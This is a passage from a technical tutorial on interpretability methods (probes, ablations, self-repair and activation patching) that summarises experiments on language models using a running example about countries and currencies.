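When the model answers correctly, the country and the currency match, so a probe for the country may be detecting the answer instead. If the model outputs "yen" for Paris and the probe still outputs "France", the probe can't just be detecting the model's answer. Probe accuracy on the model's errors should therefore be reported separately. In Sun and colleagues' balanced data, the model was wrong on half of the additions. Their best probes found the true first digit more than 90% of the time overall, so they must have been right on at least about 80% of the model's errors.

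Accuracy on errors must also be compared with the right chance level. Ravulapalli and Chadha drew the tasks in their prompts from a pool of 25, so a random guess from the pool is right 4% of the time. But with six tasks in the prompt, a probe that detects only which tasks are present can reach 17% by picking one of them. When they probed for the final value of a variable in Python programs, accuracy on three of four models was about three times the rate for guessing among all possible values, but none of the four clearly beat guessing among the values visible in the prompt.

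Even in a well-controlled test, a probe's success on a model's errors doesn't establish that the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output. One of Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes identified the right task on 95% of the questions that the fully trained Pythia-1.4B got wrong. In their two-logit counterexample, the right answer is A or B with equal probability, and the last activation encodes which. The model always gives A a score of 0 and B a score of −2 or −1, depending on the right answer. It therefore always picks A, even though the right answer can still be read from B's score.

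| Right answer | Score for A | Score for B | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | A | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | A | B |

The model is wrong whenever the right answer is B, while the probe is always right. But the output scores contain the same information as the activation, because you can tell the right answer from B's score. The information is lost only in choosing the highest score.

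Testing whether the scores have lost information requires training a second decoder on the scores and comparing it with the probe on the same questions. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, using a probe on the last activation before the output. The probe was right on 14% of the errors and the score decoder on 18%. A more sensitive comparison of their predicted probabilities also found no clear difference. With about 20 training examples per task and new wording in the test prompts, neither did much better or worse than guessing among the six tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that information was lost, but it can't rule out a loss.

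### Readable values that don't affect the output

In a language model, the clearest example so far comes from Bertolazzi and colleagues, who could read the true sum in higher layers even though the model's check for errors did not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* offers a more detailed comparison, because it probed and patched the same kinds of token layer by layer. Its 12-layer vision transformer has one token for each image patch and an extra *CLS token*, from which it predicts the number of objects. The images contained one to ten black squares and rectangles, and the trained network counted them with 100% accuracy.

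One experiment used an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy of it without the rectangle. Copying the square's middle-layer activation from the first image into the second changed the prediction from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed it from 2 to 1. Because the square was identical in both images, its token must have carried some information about the rest of the image by the middle layers.

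In a test with more objects, the donor image had three objects and the receiving image had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation raised the prediction to 2 but never to 3. The token may carry a rough signal for "more objects" that is strong enough to change the output but too imprecise for a linear probe to recover the exact count. This could explain why probes on these middle-layer tokens did so poorly.

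The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes on object tokens passed 90% accuracy but patching those tokens didn't change the prediction. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy from the middle layers on, but patching it changed the prediction only in the final layers. The paper's preliminary explanation is that attention was still moving information from the object tokens into the CLS token in the middle layers, so a patched value didn't last. The same patterns appeared across 20 pairs of images. An experimenter who patched wherever probe accuracy was highest could have chosen the final-layer object tokens and wrongly concluded that the count had no effect.

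A probe can also rely on a mixture of information that affects the output and information that hardly does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. They used a probe for whether a statement was true on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They ranked 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe's vector, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

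Tiwari and colleagues then removed equal numbers of features from three groups and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features removed | Five repeats, 23 features | Separate test statements, 28 features |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| On the probe's list only | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The features on both lists had the largest effect, but the gap was fairly small on statements that were not used in the ranking. In the main experiment, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction as a whole did affect them. These results come from one layer of one model, but they point to a risk for transfer tests. A probe might stay accurate in a new context because of features that barely affect the answer.

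### Editing an activation to fool the probe

One possible test of whether a probed value affects the output is to change the activation until the probe decodes a different value. If the model uses that value, its answer should change to match. Lepori and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer that computes the remainder of a² − b² after division by 113. Linear probes decoded a² and −b² perfectly. The researchers then used an optimiser to adjust each activation, and every time they got the probe to decode a chosen new value of a². But the model gave the answer implied by the new value in only about 1% of cases, roughly the rate of random guessing among 113 answers.

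Two other methods suggest that the model does use a², although this result seems to show otherwise. The first searches for the part of the activation that carries a², then replaces it with the same part from another run. The model gave the predicted answer 98% of the time for a² and 99% for −b², but only 1% for a + b and a − b, which the model could use to solve the same problem a different way.

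The second method is *circuit probing*, which Lepori and colleagues introduced. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns which neurons in a block to keep, so that the outputs of the kept part form a separate cluster for each value of a². To test the result, they stored one output for each value and labelled new outputs by the nearest stored one, which recovered a² 99% of the time. Switching off the selected neurons cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. But the selected part contained 53% of the parameters, so removing it might have damaged much more than the computation of a². The copying experiment is better evidence because it changed the answer to a specific predicted value.

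Circuit probing was also less misleading than the linear probe in the a² + b task. It recovered b², which the model doesn't use, with 54.9% accuracy, compared with the roughly 50% that recognising b alone would give.

The edits probably failed because the optimiser could make any change that gave the desired probe prediction. Such a change may leave unchanged the directions that the rest of the network responds to, and may damage other information. Lepori and colleagues compare the edited activations to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a classifier fail. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that the value is unused.

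Suppose a probe trained on the bare currency questions predicts the country of unseen cities equally well when the question follows a travel story, and does much better than a probe trained on the city's name alone. This is good evidence that the model still produces the country, in the same place and in a similar form. But the probe's accuracy would be the same whether later layers used the country, ignored it or had a backup for it, so it isn't evidence that they use it.

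## Removing the step from the computation

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether the answer depends on the country. It replaces the step's activation with a value that carries no information about the country. If the model then gets fewer currency questions right, it seems to need the step. If accuracy stays the same, the step seems to have no effect on the answer. The first conclusion can be wrong because the replacement value may have damaged something unrelated, and the second because another component may have taken over.

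### Choosing the replacement value

There are three common ways to replace a component's output:

- *Zero ablation* uses a vector of zeros.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

A single randomly drawn replacement gives noisy results, so McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a fourth option, which is to replace the step with a constant chosen to disturb the model as little as possible.

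An experimenter can also remove a single direction from an activation and leave the rest alone. If x is the activation and u is a vector of length 1 along which the model represents the country, then

x′ = x − (u · x)u + cu

deletes the part of x that lies along u and puts the constant c in its place. This does less collateral damage than removing a whole attention head, but it requires the right direction. If u comes from the bare questions and the model represents the country differently after a story, the ablation will leave the country in place. A new probe, trained on the ablated activations in the new context, can check for this. If it can still read the country, the ablation has failed and says nothing about whether the model needs the step.

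Zero may sound like a neutral value, but it often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with v gives a dose of

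dose(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 5, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, which removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 sets it to 3, the partner's value.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of equal numbers of true and false statements | 4 | 0 |
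| Mean of 90% true and 10% false statements | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Zero ablation pushes this neuron four times as far from the midpoint towards "false" as a real false statement would. Replacing its activation with the unbalanced mean removes almost nothing. Ahmad and colleagues found that even a balanced mean is neutral only on average, because the midpoint differs from pair to pair.

In a transfer test, the experimenter must also choose which context supplies the average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that a mean-ablated component writes the information that its reference inputs have in common. If the reference inputs are bare currency questions, the component will write information typical of bare questions into a run that contains a travel story. Accuracy could then fall because of this misplaced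 information rather than the loss of the country. If most of the reference cities were French, the average could supply the right country for Paris, and a working step would appear to have no effect.

Computing a separate average in each context, using the same balanced list of countries, is safer. Inserting the old-context average into the new context is still a useful check. If that average lowers accuracy but the new-context average does not, the drop probably comes from the old-context information in the first average.

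The averages also need to cover the right tokens. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* averages 20,000 samples separately at each token position. That suits prompts with a fixed layout, but the sixth token may be the city in a bare question and "the" in a story. Across contexts, it makes more sense to average over tokens with the same role, such as the last token of the city's name. The number of prompts used to compute the average also affects the result. When Miller and colleagues retested the John-and-Mary circuit, its score rose steadily with that number, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. A report should therefore state which inputs went into the average, how many there were and how the experimenter aligned them.

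### The CountDown verification study

Lee and colleagues used zero ablation to test how their CountDown model chooses between "(this works)" and "(not 28)". They began with the 33 attention heads that attend to the target number. To find a smaller set, they calculated from the model's weights how strongly each head would activate the feed-forward vectors associated with words like "success". They then removed heads in order of this strength until the model stopped accepting its correct solutions, which happened after three heads were removed.

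In the main test, the model generated 100 tokens on each of the 300 puzzles it had previously solved. Whenever it was about to write a verdict, Lee and colleagues set the output weights of the chosen heads to zero. They counted the ablation as successful if the model found a correct solution within those 100 tokens but failed to accept it. Removing all 33 heads succeeded almost every time, as did removing only the three. For comparison, they also removed random sets of 33 heads and of three heads, averaging the results over five draws for each size.

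Removing the "success" vectors had a weaker effect. The word "this" became less likely, but on average it remained the model's first choice. The ablation worked better when Lee and colleagues also removed vectors associated with failure, even though the solution was correct. They attribute this to inactive neurons in this model, which output a small negative number instead of zero. An inactive "failure" vector therefore pushes slightly towards "success", and removing the vector removes that push.

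Other ways of ranking the heads gave sets of 8 to 17 heads that also disrupted every verdict, at least briefly. All of these sets share one head in layer 17, but the set of eight leaves out one of the original three. So even if the original three don't matter in a new context, the model might still be using other heads to compare its result with the target.

The random baseline could also be stronger. With five draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, however large the difference. Drawing random sets of three heads from layer 17, or from the other 30 heads that attend to the target, would better test whether the effect is specific to these three. Lee and colleagues appear to have chosen the three heads using the same 300 puzzles that they report results on, so new puzzles would give a fairer estimate.

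They then repeated the ablations on the base model and the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, both of which had worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Heads removed | Share of all heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown model | 33 of 576 | 5.7% | Almost always rejects correct solutions |
| CountDown model | 3 of 576 | 0.5% | Almost always rejects correct solutions |
| Base model | 33 of 576 | 5.7% | Almost always gives a wrong verdict, at least briefly |
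| Base model | 3 of 576 | 0.5% | Gives a wrong verdict less often |
| 14B reasoning model | 552 of 1,920 | 29% | Mostly gives a wrong verdict, then corrects it |
| 14B reasoning model | 351 of 1,920 | 18% | As with 552 heads, but more often |

The base model has the same architecture as the CountDown model, so Lee and colleagues could remove the same heads. In the 14B model they had to search for heads again, and the result depended on the minimum attention to the target number they required of a head. They chose a threshold of 5%. At 10%, the ablation caused a lasting wrong verdict in only 0.4% of cases and a temporary one in 25%, perhaps because the remaining heads compensated. At 2.5%, they removed so many heads that the model often stopped using the CountDown format. Removing 351 heads disrupted the verdict more often than removing 552, so some of the extra heads may not help with checking,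 or may even interfere with it.

The 14B model's corrections may not be evidence of a backup, because Lee and colleagues describe switching the heads off only when a verdict in the usual format was due. If that is what they did, the same heads may have been active again while the model wrote its correction. Keeping the heads off until the final answer would show whether the model can correct itself without them.

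All three models seem to check a solution using heads that attend to the target, which fits with the idea that training on CountDown strengthened an existing comparison. But the experiments don't show that the model would reuse the check in a different task, because all three models played the same game with the target stated in the prompt. The base model and the 14B model also saw worked examples in the expected format, including the verdicts.

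### Baselines for large ablations

Removing 29% of a model's heads could impair many abilities at once. Comparing the result with the removal of a random set of equal size helps to control for this, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows why this control may not be enough. Li and Subramani studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most, then removed those that recurred across at least half of the examples.

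For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks, which is the usual standard for calling the chosen components important to the task. But removing the components chosen for other tasks lowered accuracy almost as much. Averaged over models and tasks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with the other. The sets chosen for different tasks overlapped heavily, largely because they contained many of the same feed-forward blocks. The conclusions held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

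A random baseline therefore can't distinguish a step from components that the model needs for almost everything. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to test the same ablation on a different task or remove a different task's components. In the currency example, a control question after the travel story could be "Which city does the story mention?", which the model can answer without the country. If removing the supposed country step makes the model fail on both this question and the currency question, the ablation has probably removed more than the country.

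Li and Subramani got more specific results with individual neurons. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so an experimenter who finds a neuron-level step on some bare questions may miss it on others, even before changing the context.

### How a backup can make a used step look idle

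In the invented data, removing the country lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on bare questions but by only 2 when the question follows a travel story. The model may stop using the country after the story. Alternatively, the story might contain the word "French", which would give the model a second source of the same information. In that case, the country step could still affect the answer in every intact run, and the second source would replace it only after ablation.

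McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. When they removed whole attention layers, later layers often responded quite predictably. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how later layers responded. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't fully explain why models learn to compensate, as earlier researchers had suggested it might.

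Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more to the answer. The rest came from feed-forward blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text as well as narrow tasks. They measure it as

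self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 1 to the correct answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.3, the self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. On average, self-repair made up for only part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

A transformer's normalisation step can cause part of this effect without any other component taking over. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is magnified. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation,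 although they used a different task and measure.

The paper argues that most of what looks like self-repair exists before the ablation. When the researchers gradually weakened the main true-or-false neurons, later neurons responded along an almost straight line. A component that switched on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were *counterweights*, which push harder against the verdict as the main signal gets stronger and so push less when an experimenter removes it. The researchers chose the candidates for their links to words about truth, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

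Suppose a step contributes S to the output, where S is 1 when the step is intact and 0 when it is removed. A second component contributes −0.7S if it only offsets the step, or 0.7 − 0.7S if it can also compute the answer without the step.

| | Pure counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Step removed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Second component removed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

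In both cases, removing the step lowers the output by 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. But with the counterweight, the whole output depends on the step, while with the backup, 70% of the output remains without it. Both second components respond linearly to the step, so a proportional change in output when the step is partly removed doesn't rule out a backup. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to remove the second component as well. Once the step is gone, removing the counterweight changes nothing, while removing the backup eliminates the remaining 0.7.

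*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of joint removal to GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences. The model normally scored the correct name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Removing the three main heads that copy the correct name changed this gap by only 0.28, so an experimenter might have concluded that they hardly mattered. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

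Gong and colleagues looked for such backups without knowing them in advance. They measured how much removing each remaining head changed the output, first with the three main heads intact and then with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

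The search could have found heads that matter whenever the model is damaged. To check this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, in how much removing them hurt the task, and in how much it changed the output overall. Removing these sets instead of the main heads did not expose the known backups, which ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time.

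An experimenter can also prevent a backup from responding without removing it. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact run. The correct name's lead fell sharply, which suggests that these heads had been preserving it by changing their outputs.

Measuring the step's direct effect also avoids compensation, because it holds all other components at their original values. This works for components that write the answer themselves, such as the name-copying heads, but it works poorly for a step like the country, which may add "France" to the residual stream for later layers to turn into "euro". McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. For the country, it is better to hold the suspected backup, such as the heads that read "French" in the story, at its original value. If accuracy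 then falls by much more than 2 points, the model may have been using the country step all along. The experimenter should run the same joint test on the bare questions and on matched wrong sets, because removing more of a network usually does more damage.

### When the ablation breaks something else

An ablation can also make an unused step look necessary. Later layers were trained on the activations that the network normally produces, and they may behave erratically when given others. Zero ablation is especially risky because it can change the size of the residual stream considerably. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding it or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation.

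An average activation can also be unlike those the model normally produces. In the arithmetic example from the previous section, the model arranged the digits 0 to 9 roughly in a circle. Their average lies near the centre, where there is no digit. Replacing a digit's activation with this average removes the digit but also gives the next layer an input it may never have received.

Even combining two normal activations can create an abnormal one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations lie within a distance r of the origin, including one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three popular intervention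 methods moved activations in language models away from their normal distribution.

This is harmless if the unusual part of the activation has no effect on later layers. It is a problem when the unusual part activates a *hidden pathway*, a route through the network that is inactive on normal inputs, because the output then reflects a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

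Measuring how far the altered activation is from normal ones seems a natural way to look for this problem. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that idea by building hidden pathways into four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. Liu and Chen could tell whether an intervention's success depended on the pathways by switching them off afterward.

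Distance from normal activations was a poor way to detect interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. Each detector's score is how often it ranked such an intervention above one that succeeded genuinely, where 50% is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored 21% to 46%, so interventions that used the hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, these measures never scored above 62%.

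A better test, used by Liu and Chen, is to rerun the model with the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 82% to 100% when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons outside their normal range. In the three larger models, it scored only 39% to 70% when each neuron stayed within its range but their combination was unusual.

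It is less clear how often such pathways affect experiments on ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes from one method that searches for effective interventions were suspicious on the verb task. That method was barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, so the figure is weak evidence about routine ablations. Liu and Chen tested interventions meant to produce a particular answer, whereas ablations usually aim only to remove information, so their range test may work differently for ablations.

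The simplest way to check an ablation of the country is to repeat it with several replacement values. If zero ablation lowers accuracy after a travel story by 30 points but balanced mean and resample ablation lower it by 2, the larger drop probably comes from the zeros rather than from the loss of the country. If the ablation removed only the country, the model's wrong answers should still name a currency, so unrelated text probably means that the model has lost something more general.

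## Swapping the step's value between runs and contexts

Activation patching replaces the country with another country instead of removing it. The experimenter can then predict a specific new answer, which makes the result easier to interpret than a loss of accuracy after ablation.

### Running a patch

On the bare currency questions, the procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Tokyo question (the donor run) and save the activation at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the city's name.
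2. Run it on the Paris question (the receiving run) and record the output.
3. Run the Paris question again, write the saved activation over the one at the same layer and token, and let everything after it run as usual.

If the activation carries the country and later layers use it, the answer should change from the euro to the yen. Let D be the yen logit minus the euro logit. If D is −4 for Paris, 4 for Tokyo and −1 after the patch, Zhang and Nanda's formula gives a normalised effect of

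(−1 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 3/8 = 0.375

The model still answers "euro", because in this example the answer changes only when the effect passes 0.5. Someone who only counted changed answers would miss the effect.

When the two runs come from different contexts, the value of D for Tokyo should come from the receiving context. If the patch goes into a prompt with the Paris question after a travel story, the right comparison is the effect of changing Paris to Tokyo in that prompt. Otherwise the denominator includes the effect of the story as well as the effect of the city.

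Suppose a patch makes 60 of 100 correct answers wrong. Later layers may use the country, or the patch may have damaged the model. If 57 of the 60 wrong answers name the donor's currency, damage is an unlikely explanation, because a damaged model choosing at random among 20 currencies would name the donor's only about three times. With four currencies, it would name the donor's about 20 times, so the test is weaker but still informative.

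If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information may be somewhere else, which is how *PatchLens* interprets this result. It's also possible that later layers didn't use the new value, or that information about the country from another source outweighed it.

Measuring only how far the output moves doesn't test whether it changed as predicted. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swaps activations between two contexts, in both directions and at every layer. It divides the KL divergence between the swapped and original outputs by the divergence between the two contexts' original outputs, and treats ratios far above 1 as a sign of strong causal influence. But a patch that makes the model produce nonsense could also give a large ratio. The paper's other measure, the share of the top ten predicted tokens that match the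 donor context, is better suited to a transfer test.

### Choosing a direction

Copying within the old context is the positive control. The other three directions answer different questions.

| Direction | Donor run | Receiving run | What a change to "yen" suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to old | Tokyo after a story | Paris, bare question | The new context produces a country that the old route can use |
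| Old to new | Tokyo, bare question | Paris after a story | Later layers in the new context respond to a good value |
| New to new | Tokyo after a story | Paris after a story | The new context produces the country, and later layers respond to it |

A patch between contexts may also carry information about the story, or about its absence. To check whether this matters, the experimenter can copy the Paris activation from one context into the Paris question in the other. The answer should still be the euro. If it isn't, a failure to produce the yen in the main test may come from this extra information.

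The story also has to come before the patched token. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which patches models that take both text and images, skips the positions before two text prompts first differ, because both runs have identical activations there. If the new context added text only after the city's name, a new-to-old patch at the city would copy in an activation identical to the one it replaces, so the patch would succeed without testing the new context.

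### New to old: does the new context produce a usable value?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used new-to-old patches to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The paper tested five tasks: completing the John-and-Mary sentences, deciding whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. For each task, it made two changes that lowered accuracy, such as adding typos, changing the currency symbol or adding a distracting option.

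They took the intermediate variable for each task from earlier research. For the John-and-Mary sentences, it is whether the answer is the first or the second name. To locate this variable, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a subspace, or set of directions, to copy. If P extracts the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, then

patched = receiving − P(receiving) + P(donor)

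DAS adjusts the subspace until the patched model gives the answers the hypothesis predicts. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of examples from the old context, all of which the model had answered correctly.

They then held the subspace fixed and tested new questions by *counterfactual simulation*:

1. Run the model on a new-context question and save the part of the activation in the subspace.
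2. Insert it into several *verified examples*, which are old-context questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the model gives the answer that the inserted value should produce.

For example, if the correct answer for the new sentence is its second name, the model should now answer the old sentences with their own second names. The more often this happens, the more likely the model is to answer the new question correctly. Huang and colleagues measured these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

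Replacing the English names with Chinese ones reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. Transplanting the step's value separated the right answers from the wrong ones almost perfectly.

| Method | AUC with Chinese names |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.997 |
| Probe at the located variable | 0.806 |
| Model's confidence | 0.767 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.607 |

Both probes learned to predict correctness directly. The probe at the located variable used the same site as the transplants but did much worse than they did. This suggests that testing whether the old route can use a value gives information that a probe may miss.

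Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. With longer Harry Potter passages, it scored 0.860, compared with 0.931 for confidence. With a reworded version of the same task, it led 0.772 to 0.739, but this gap was smaller than the variation between repeats. Its score also depended on how Huang and colleagues compared the outputs. With a new currency symbol, the score was 0.856 when they extracted the final answer and 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the first tokens.

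The results for Chinese names suggest that when the model made an error, it had usually failed to produce a usable value. They don't show that the model reads its own value when it answers correctly, because the transplants changed only the old runs. The model might produce the position of the right name but find the name through a shortcut. On the city task, the located variable is the country, which is also the final answer, so that task provides little evidence about a step before the answer.

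A transplant can also succeed when the model's answer in the new context is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer activations passed the swapping test but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. Suppose the model answers a question about Tokyo wrongly after a story, but transplanting its activation into a question without the story still produces "yen". The error then probably occurs after the country step.

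### Old to new: would later layers use a good value?

An old-to-new patch inserts a value that worked in the old context into the new one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses this approach to study why models do badly when a prompt contains few examples. The prompts listed patterns of three arbitrary words, such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. The model had to complete the last pattern. Gemma 2-2B reached 99% accuracy with ten examples, but only about 17% on ABA with one example.

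Earlier research divided the relevant attention heads into three groups. Abstraction heads represent the role of each word in an example, induction heads apply the pattern to the last line, and retrieval heads fetch the word to output. Wessel copied the outputs of these heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, using 200 prompt pairs for each rule. In each pair, the one-example prompt used the last of the ten examples, and both prompts had the same line to complete.

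| Copied into the one-example prompt | Accuracy on ABA |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% |
| Abstraction heads | 19.5% |
| Induction heads | 70.5% |
| Induction heads, donor with different words | 54.0% |
| Retrieval heads | 67.0% |
| All three groups | 87.5% |
| Same number of random heads from outside the circuit | 9.0% |

Copying random heads from a longer prompt lowered accuracy, so the choice of heads matters. But the donor and receiving prompts had the same correct answer, and the copied heads may simply have carried that word over. Wessel argues that if the heads did only this, accuracy would reach the 99% of the ten-example prompts, and that copying the retrieval heads alone fell well short of copying all three groups. The heads could still have carried over part of the answer's signal, which could produce any accuracy between 17% and 99%.

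The donor with different words is better evidence because it followed the same rule, but its answer was a word that did not appear in the receiving prompt, so copying that answer could not help. It still produced about 69% of the matched donor's improvement. In Llama 3.1-8B, both donors raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83%. Wessel ran this control only for the induction heads, so the control doesn't show how much of the rise to 87.5% came from the rule and how much from the answer.

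Later computation in a one-example prompt can therefore use a rule taken from a longer prompt. This suggests that the weakness is in producing the rule rather than using it. Copying only the abstraction heads had less consistent effects. It hardly helped Gemma, but it raised Llama's accuracy on ABA to 82%.

Wessel also patched prompts that contained no examples, only the two words to continue. Copying the induction and retrieval heads raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%. Gemma continued the same prompt with the first word or the second, depending on whether the donor had followed ABA or ABB. The donors contained the same two words as the prompts, so the patches could again have carried the answer. But copying only the induction heads from a donor with different words raised accuracy from 1% to 23%.

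Patching the step's value from the old context into the new one can change the output even when the model doesn't compute that step in the new context. For example, a prompt without examples gives the model no rule to infer, but a rule patched in from a prompt with examples can still change the answer. Similarly, if the value from a Tokyo prompt with no story changes the answer to a Paris prompt that follows a story, the later layers can use a country in the new context, but the model may not have been producing one there.

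### New to new: production and reading together

The weekday swaps by David and Fomin were new-to-new patches, because the donor activation came from a prompt with the same scrambled order. These swaps worked, which shows that later layers responded to a value produced in the new context. David and Fomin also swapped the number of steps to count forward from a day. The answer matched the new number every time in Gemma-31B and 96% of the time in Qwen-27B, but only 46% and 62% of the time in the two smallest Gemma models.

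The layer affects what such a result means. When David and Fomin wrote the donor day at the wrong token within roughly the first fifth of the network, the answer still changed. By 45% of the way through, it changed only when they used the right token. They ran this control at only two depths where the main patch worked, so token position could start to matter anywhere between them. Their explanation is that early activations mostly identify the day, and the model connects it to the stated order later.

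An early patch is much like changing a word in the prompt. If an experimenter copies Tokyo's activation into the Paris position at layer 1, the model should answer "yen", just as it would if the prompt said "Tokyo". This happens even if the model links cities directly to currencies without using the country. The patch needs to come after the model has computed the country and before it converts the country into a currency. A probe can suggest where to try patching first.

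In models with two to nine billion parameters, David and Fomin's day swap worked only in early layers, or under only one of the two orders. So the same test can support different conclusions about two models in the same family.

Wessel's one-example prompts show why it is useful to compare effect sizes. For ABB, swapping the main induction head between two prompts with opposite rules shifted the logit difference by 0.9 when the prompts had one example and by 7.4 when they had ten. Later computation already responded to the head with one example, but the effect was about eight times smaller. Wessel kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, so the 0.9 shift may not represent the many one-example prompts that the model got wrong.

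Together, the three directions support the following conclusions, provided that the positive control works and the failures are small enough to count as negligible.

| New to old | Old to new | New to new | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | The step works in the new context, in much the same form |
| fails | fails | works | The step works, but its value has a different form |
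| works | fails | fails | The model produces the value, but later layers don't respond to it |
| fails | works | fails | Later layers could use the value, but the model doesn't produce a usable one |
| fails | fails | fails | The step is absent or somewhere else, or the patch missed part of it |

Other combinations can occur when an effect is close to the threshold for changing the answer. A second clue to the country can also hide an effect. For example, the word "French" in the story may keep the answer at "euro" even though the patched country pushes it towards "yen". D would still rise, so the results should include both D and the number of changed answers.

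When all three directions fail, the next step is to patch several tokens at once. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example with two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

### Wrong positions and copied answers

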